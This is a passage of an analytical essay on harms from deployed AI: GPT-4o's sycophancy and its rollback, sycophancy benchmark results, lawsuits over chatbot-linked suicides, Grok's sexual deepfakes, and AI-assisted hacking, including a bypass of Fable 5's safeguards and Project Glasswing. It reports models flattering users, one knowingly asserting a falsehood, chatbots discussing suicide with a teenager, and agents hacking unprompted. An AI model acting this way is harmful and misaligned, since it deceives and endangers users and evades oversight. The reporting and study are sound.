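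Public pressure was also less effective against milder flattery. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman admitted on X had made the model too sycophantic. There had been signs of trouble with ChatGPT that month, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default for months, its flattery less obvious than that of the ridiculous version OpenAI had noticed within days.

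GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI had planned to retire the older model then, but kept it available after some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, noted that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was by then at the centre of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. After forcing OpenAI to withdraw one flattering model in April, the public had helped keep another in use for about six months past its planned retirement.

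### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

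For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The first results were good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of test messages and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

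Outside researchers found a smaller improvement under harsher conditions. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Human graders recorded each instance of overt praise and rated its strength from 1 to 3. In the ChatGPT app, the average per turn fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user on almost every turn, and more often than it pushed back.

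Kirgis and colleagues also found that a good result can go out of date quickly. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the version OpenAI offered to outside developers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour on these conversations. In October, under the same name, it showed roughly the reverse. This change was an improvement, but a researcher relying on the name would have had no warning if the model had got worse.

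OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the opposite direction. After users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the accompanying goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

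Models released in 2026 still give way to users who persist. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a confident but mistaken user and argue with each model for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions assumed something false, and another 100 rested on a stereotype. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. On the twelfth turn it agreed that the lights weigh cars, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's error as its own view.

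| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include questions that the model got wrong at the start, between 2% and 8% for these models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in daily use. But a developer who stopped testing GPT-5.6 Terra after five turns would have found no failures on the stereotypes, though the model later failed on one in five of them.

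Test results also depend on whether researchers use a model's consumer app or its API. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, most of them told by the person other readers had judged to be at fault. They counted an answer as sycophantic if, for example, it softened its criticism or accepted the user's version of events. ChatGPT-5.3 did this in 81.6% of cases in the app but in 63.6% through the API, which most researchers use. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, while DeepSeek was less so. Some of this behaviour is ordinary tact, so the totals overstate the problem. On a stricter measure, how often a model sided with both parties when each told the story, ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app than through the API.

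These tests differ too much from OpenAI's own to show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since GPT-5. OpenAI has also changed what it reports. The safety section of *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, which are closer to the serious harms, but it has no separate score for sycophancy. One of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its trial with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate afterwards why the two results differed. The decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025 because this trial measured harmful answers and not just whether users were pleased. But a small trial can easily miss a rare failure, and the harm from even one failure involving self-harm may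 be irreversible.

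## Chatbot-linked deaths and sexual deepfakes: permanent harm to individuals

When a chatbot contributes to a suicide, or someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real person, society continues to function and the developer can improve the model. These harms are as hard to repair as a catastrophe, but they can be as frequent as faults that are easy to repair. A quick fix therefore prevents a lot of further harm, but it can't undo the harm to earlier victims.

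### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. This was 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, so withdrawing that update could not have helped him. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that over several months ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning, and offered to draft a suicide note. The parents blame design choices such as the chatbot's memory of personal details, its human-like expressions of empathy and its habit of agreeing. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. In May 2024 it replaced an instruction to refuse requests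 for self-harm content with one to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

The family also claims that OpenAI's software detected the danger. According to the complaint's counts, as summarised by Tech Policy Press, automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. Yet no system stopped a conversation. If the counts are right, OpenAI had a record of the failure long before anyone responsible noticed it. Automatic flags shorten the detection delay only if a person reads them or the software acts on them.

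OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Carrier Management, 2025). He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, because its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The company said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

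The main facts on each side could all be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. The family's lawyers found a sign of the same weakness in the system card for GPT-5, where GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5% in longer conversations. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before releasing it. If so, the company could have found this weakness in its own tests, without any users.

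None of this settles whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, and his earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder to establish. Users with such a history are also among those who most need working safeguards.

On the day Adam died, Altman defended iterative deployment at the TED2025 conference as a way of "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". That was a reasonable description of the stakes for society in 2025, but the stakes can be high for a single user.

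### The other families and the states

Fortune reported in November 2025 on seven more lawsuits, brought on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The other three alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. A delusion can end, and a person may recover some of what they lost to it, such as a job. All seven suits claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

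The bank managing the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself in August 2025. Adams was not the user in this case, and she had not agreed to any risk from her son's use of ChatGPT.

Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 of these cases, including the Raines', into a single proceeding in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported, and has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The cases have therefore produced many allegations but,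 so far, no finding about what caused any of the deaths.

In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that, by the father's count, "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so Mathias was presumably talking to a later model by then. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI had a year to learn from the earlier deaths and a similar failure still occurred.

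On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida also wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

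On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. The main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. This could be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state may only have to show that the company misdescribed the risk, not that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. The states are asking for changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

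*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. These protections include parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports the company's claim that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. But an average is a poor guide to how long the heaviest users spend, and the Raines allege that Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

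### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people may belong to both groups.

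These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. Suicidal planning is also common enough that any service this large will have some users who are planning suicide. US health authorities estimate that 3.7 million American adults, or about 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. That yearly figure for one country isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's weekly one, but it shows that we should expect a large count even if the chatbot has no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT's users with similar people who don't use it, or compare users of two versions.

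The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100,000 of those 1.2 million people, its answers lead to one death and prevent two. In a week, they would lead to 12 deaths and prevent 24, a net gain of 12 lives. The courts would hear only about the deaths. Many of the people saved might never know that an answer had helped save them, and OpenAI's records would not show it either. If the answers instead led to two deaths for every one they prevented, the records might look much the same. Learning from release works badly here because the developer sees the conversation but usually doesn't see what happens next.

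OpenAI used what it had seen to update GPT-5. In the same announcement, it reported that the updated model gave the kind of answer it wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in real use should be well below 9%. But the test relies on clinicians' judgement of what a good answer is, and doesn't measure whether fewer people die.

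### The sexualised images made with Grok

In the second case, it was clear what the model had done because the results were public. In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, another of Musk's companies. A user could reply to a woman's post with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture underneath. These pictures were deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people in situations that never happened.

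The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in nine days around the new year, at least 1.8 million of which were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its estimate covered a longer period and included men and children as well as women. The centre did not examine users' requests, so its total may include images of people who had consented or who don't exist. Neither estimate includes images people made privately in Grok's separate app.

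The surge of images lasted about three weeks. Musk answered some of the early pictures with laughing emojis, then warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but still let subscribers make them. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. When Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, often after they had told it that the person did not consent.

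The public discovered this failure almost instantly, but the company took time to decide how to respond. At the rate the New York Times found, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women. There had been earlier warnings. In August 2025, according to Law360, 47 state attorneys general urged a group of technology companies to curb deepfake pornography, which they said "overwhelmingly" targets women and girls. That same month, four months before the much larger failure, a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's own video tool would produce topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

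Changing Grok prevented some new images but did not remove those it had already made. Once Grok has posted a picture, anyone can save it, send it to the victim's employer or upload it to another site. X can delete the copies on its own servers, but the victim usually has to find the rest, searching for humiliating pictures of herself and reporting them one by one. If websites removed 99% of 1.8 million images, 18,000 would remain, and a single copy can start the spread again. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This shortens the exposure, but the victim must first find out that the images exist.

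Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, a ban that also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban through an amendment that came into force in July, about six months after the Grok episode and too late for people whose images were already circulating in January. The ban shifts the burden from victims, who had to find and report each image, to companies, which may not offer the tools.

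### Learning from people who never agreed

Doctors who test a new drug have to tell volunteers about the risks and let them leave at any time. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued in a 2016 article, *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, that introducing a new technology is also an experiment when nobody has enough experience to know its risks and benefits. He adapted the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for such experiments, grouped under avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice.

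Van de Poel did not require consent from everyone affected, because a new technology may affect millions and a single refusal would stop it for all of them. He asked instead that people be informed, that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and that the people in it be able to influence it and withdraw. Other conditions make up for the missing consent. There must be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the experimenter must watch for harm and be able and willing to stop. Vulnerable people must have extra protection or be left out. Someone must reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it.

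Grok's image editing fails nearly all of these. A tester at xAI could have learned what Grok would do by typing one request, so there was no need to test it on the public. X released the feature to a huge number of people without first trying it with a small group. The women in the pictures could not opt out, because even if they closed their X accounts, anyone with a photograph of them could still upload it. No public body had approved the experiment, and European lawmakers later banned such tools.

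ChatGPT is a harder case because adult users know that they are talking to an AI, can stop, and have accepted terms that mention its errors. But this consent is weak, since few people read the terms, and OpenAI's own staff did not know in advance how GPT-4o would affect someone over months of daily use. It is weaker still for a 16-year-old. OpenAI says that users under 18 need a parent's permission, but a parent who approves help with geometry has hardly agreed to everything that may follow. Mathias Habib's father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

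OpenAI had another way to learn that its safeguards weaken after many messages. It could have tested long conversations in the laboratory, with staff or another AI playing a user in crisis, so it had little excuse for discovering the problem through users. Such tests could not have shown whether months of reliance on a chatbot leave lonely people better or worse off, because that takes real people and a lot of time. The ethical way to find out would be to study informed adults and follow up on their health, with teenagers and people at known risk either left out or given extra care.

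Monitoring conflicts with another of van de Poel's conditions, that experimenters respect privacy. To act on every flagged message, OpenAI would have to let staff read some of the most intimate things people write. Many users would object, and some might stop confiding in anyone. But software can offer a crisis line or end a discussion of suicide methods without a person reading anything. Privacy is a much weaker objection to these automated responses than to calling the police.

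### Who bears the loss

Van de Poel's last condition is that irreversible harm be compensated, and OpenAI's defences in court would make compensation harder to get. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which that rule would not apply. If it wins that argument, families will have to prove carelessness or some other fault, and more of their losses will go uncompensated. OpenAI also argues from its terms of use that the user is responsible, and in Adam's case the user was a child. OpenAI is entitled to make these arguments, and it shouldn't have to pay for deaths it did not cause. But a company that defends early release because of what it learns from users has a weak moral claim to leave their families uncompensated when the release causes harm.

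Wildavsky's point that refusing a technology also harms people applies here. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians an assistant built on GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the early lawsuits. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits, and independent doctors who reviewed records found that clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients were also slightly less likely to say later that they felt no better, but that difference could be due to chance. For mental health, the best early evidence is a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, far more than among people on a waiting list.

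Both results are good reasons not to ban chatbots, but weaker reasons to release one with the safeguards ChatGPT had in 2025. The benefits came with protections roughly like those the families say were missing. In Nairobi, the model's output reached patients only through a clinician. The Dartmouth team built Therabot for therapy and had staff watch its conversations and step in when someone was at risk.

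The case against a safeguard depends on how much benefit it removes. Testing long conversations before release would have delayed GPT-4o somewhat, and its users would have kept using the previous model in the meantime. A rule that ends every conversation about suicide could do real damage, because a person who has finally confided in a chatbot may take a refusal as one more rejection. That risk is a respectable argument for OpenAI's decision in 2024 to let ChatGPT continue such conversations, whatever the company's motives were, but it doesn't justify discussing suicide methods with a teenager. Blocking Grok from undressing strangers in pictures would have removed even less benefit, since people could still have edited pictures of almost anything else.

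## Hacking with AI: damage that defenders can repair if they have time

People can repair only some of the harm that hacking causes. A company can restore its systems from backups, change its passwords and correct the flaw that let the hacker in. But it can't make stolen files secret again, and an attack that shuts down a hospital may kill patients. Unlike with the deaths and deepfakes, though, defenders can do much of the repair in advance. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker crash a program, read its data or take control of it. Once the program's makers publish a patch, or corrected version, anyone who installs it is safe from attacks on that flaw. The harm an AI model does by helping hackers therefore depends a great deal on whether defenders find and fix the flaws before hackers use them.

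### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations' computers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

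Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its filters for hacking requests and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. It did not say when the campaign had begun, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went undetected.

Closing the hackers' accounts did not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and only the victims could shut those teams out.

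In June 2025, Anthropic identified a case in which criminals used Claude for hacking but directed the work themselves. A more automated campaign followed within about three months. The smaller failure came first, as Stein-Perlman expected for this kind of misuse, but it did not give Anthropic enough time or information to prevent the larger one.

Claude's mistakes also limited the damage. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Defenders can't count on this for long, because developers are trying to fix the same fault for ordinary users.

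Anthropic argued in its report that it should keep releasing models, even though people can misuse them in this way, because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to give the abilities to defenders, but a weaker reason to give them to everybody at the same time.

### Giving defenders access first

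On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it to large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

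Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programs' makers have since patched both vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 mainly gave researchers time to study the risk. Anthropic's partners could use their time to reduce it, since later attackers could not use any flaw they had fixed.

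Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them for a model as capable as Mythos. This plan still involves learning from release, but with a model whose failures do less harm. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said in May that it was withholding Mythos-class models from the public because no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards that would prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access.

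Other developers came to similar conclusions. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The month before, AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The companies called the time remaining "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Days after the letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

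This approach relies on choosing the right people. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task. At the lowest professional level, for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. At the next level, for people authorised to test a client's systems by attacking them, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. An attacker who passed the vetting for that level, or stole the account of someone who had, would face no effective technical barrier on tasks like these.

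### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

On 9 June, eighteen days after its May report on Glasswing, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards, and it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

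Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order came at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) was running a script that sent repeated requests to Fable, a model used by the public, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

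The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra ability, and they could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was withdrawn.

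Anthropic can consistently call a model uniquely dangerous and dismiss a bypass as adding nothing to what other models offer, because a model can have dangerous abilities that a particular bypass doesn't unlock. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*, a law firm's commentary, objects that Anthropic cannot make both claims. Anthropic said that the Amazon method unlocked only routine defensive work. But it also expected that somebody would eventually find a method that unlocked much more, and officials who had just learned of a bypass could not immediately know how much it unlocked.

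That uncertainty could justify a short suspension. This one lasted until 1 July, the day after the government lifted its order. Defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, until some American organisations regained it following government approval on 26 June. Anthropic used the time to train a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

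Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. It has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Officials could at least use it to tell a bypass like Amazon's from one that requires immediate withdrawal.

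### Whether the head start works

Finding a flaw protects nobody until its makers write a patch and users install it. Suppose that each flaw has the same chance of repair every day, that repair takes τ days on average and that attackers get an equally capable model after H days. The share of flaws still open when the attackers catch up is then

e^(−H/τ)

The table gives this share for some invented values.

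| Average time to repair | 90-day head start | 180-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 37% | 14% |
| 180 days | 61% | 37% |

Halving the time defenders need to repair flaws helps as much as doubling their head start. Anthropic may therefore have put too much of its initial support into finding flaws rather than fixing them. It promised up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, although partners could also use the model to write patches.

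By May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company acknowledged in its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the main limit was now checking, reporting and patching them. According to the same update, as quoted on longform.social, maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

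The backlog had grown by November. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

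Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more reported but not fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Those counts give a repair rate of only 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to flaws that maintainers had patched but the ledger did not mark as fixed. The better estimate of how many patches exist is therefore 629, though neither number measures how many users have installed them.

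Many of the reports were also recent, so a low share was expected. But this does not fully explain the trend in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to its ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15 and the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. That person may be an attacker or another defender who will fix it.

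Unreliable reports slow repairs down further. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six only minor ones. Anthropic's dashboard lists an accuracy of 94.2%, but that covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about a sixth of the total. Maintainers can also ask for unchecked findings, which they then have to check themselves. KIberblick, which runs a small service that verifies every finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. KIberblick has an interest in promoting its own approach, but a maintainer with limited time probably benefits more from a few verified reports than from a large number of doubtful ones.

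Companies that repair their own software seem to do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, The Hacker News reported, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Outsiders can't see most of these repairs, so the open-source figures may make the whole project look worse than it is.

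VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the share of flaws that attackers exploit across all software at about 1.4%, which would mean about six out of 442. Garrity took the low number as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It may also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of a head start. The difference could also be luck, since there would be about a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer if each flaw independently had a 1.4% chance of being exploited.

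The number of exploited vulnerabilities can rise even if the exploited share stays at 1.4%. Clubic reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. If 1.4% of those are exploited, that is about 1,400, roughly double the number for 2025. Attackers may also be using flaws that no one has recorded yet.

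The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that there was much of a head start. He denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. If he is right, attackers already had equivalent tools, and restricting Mythos mostly kept it from defenders outside the chosen group. However, Techzine reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, from beginning to end. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so other models could match Mythos at finding flaws and still be less dangerous.

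### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws take far longer to repair than a mistake in a program. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods, which may mean changing every device and service that uses them. The companies recommended newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, that do not have the same weaknesses.

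Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first. They did not publish their methods, name the affected algorithms or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. By the table's measure, even a one-year head start would count as short if the average organisation needed two years.

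Anthropic treated an earlier discovery differently. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common encryption method. The company published both because neither affected any system in use, so the disclosure helped researchers and put nobody at risk. The methods affected in December were in use, and explaining the weakness would have helped attackers long before most defenders could respond.

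Because of this secrecy, organisations have to start an expensive change without being able to judge the danger for themselves. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The secrecy may not last either, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and a third developer or a foreign government could plausibly do the same. The companies argued in their statement that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for looking for such weaknesses in the laboratory, where the finder can choose whom to tell, rather than leaving a public user to find them first and make that choice.

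Some of the damage may also be impossible to repair. If any of the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has already copied encrypted messages could read them once the attack becomes known. Switching to a new standard protects only what people send afterwards.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

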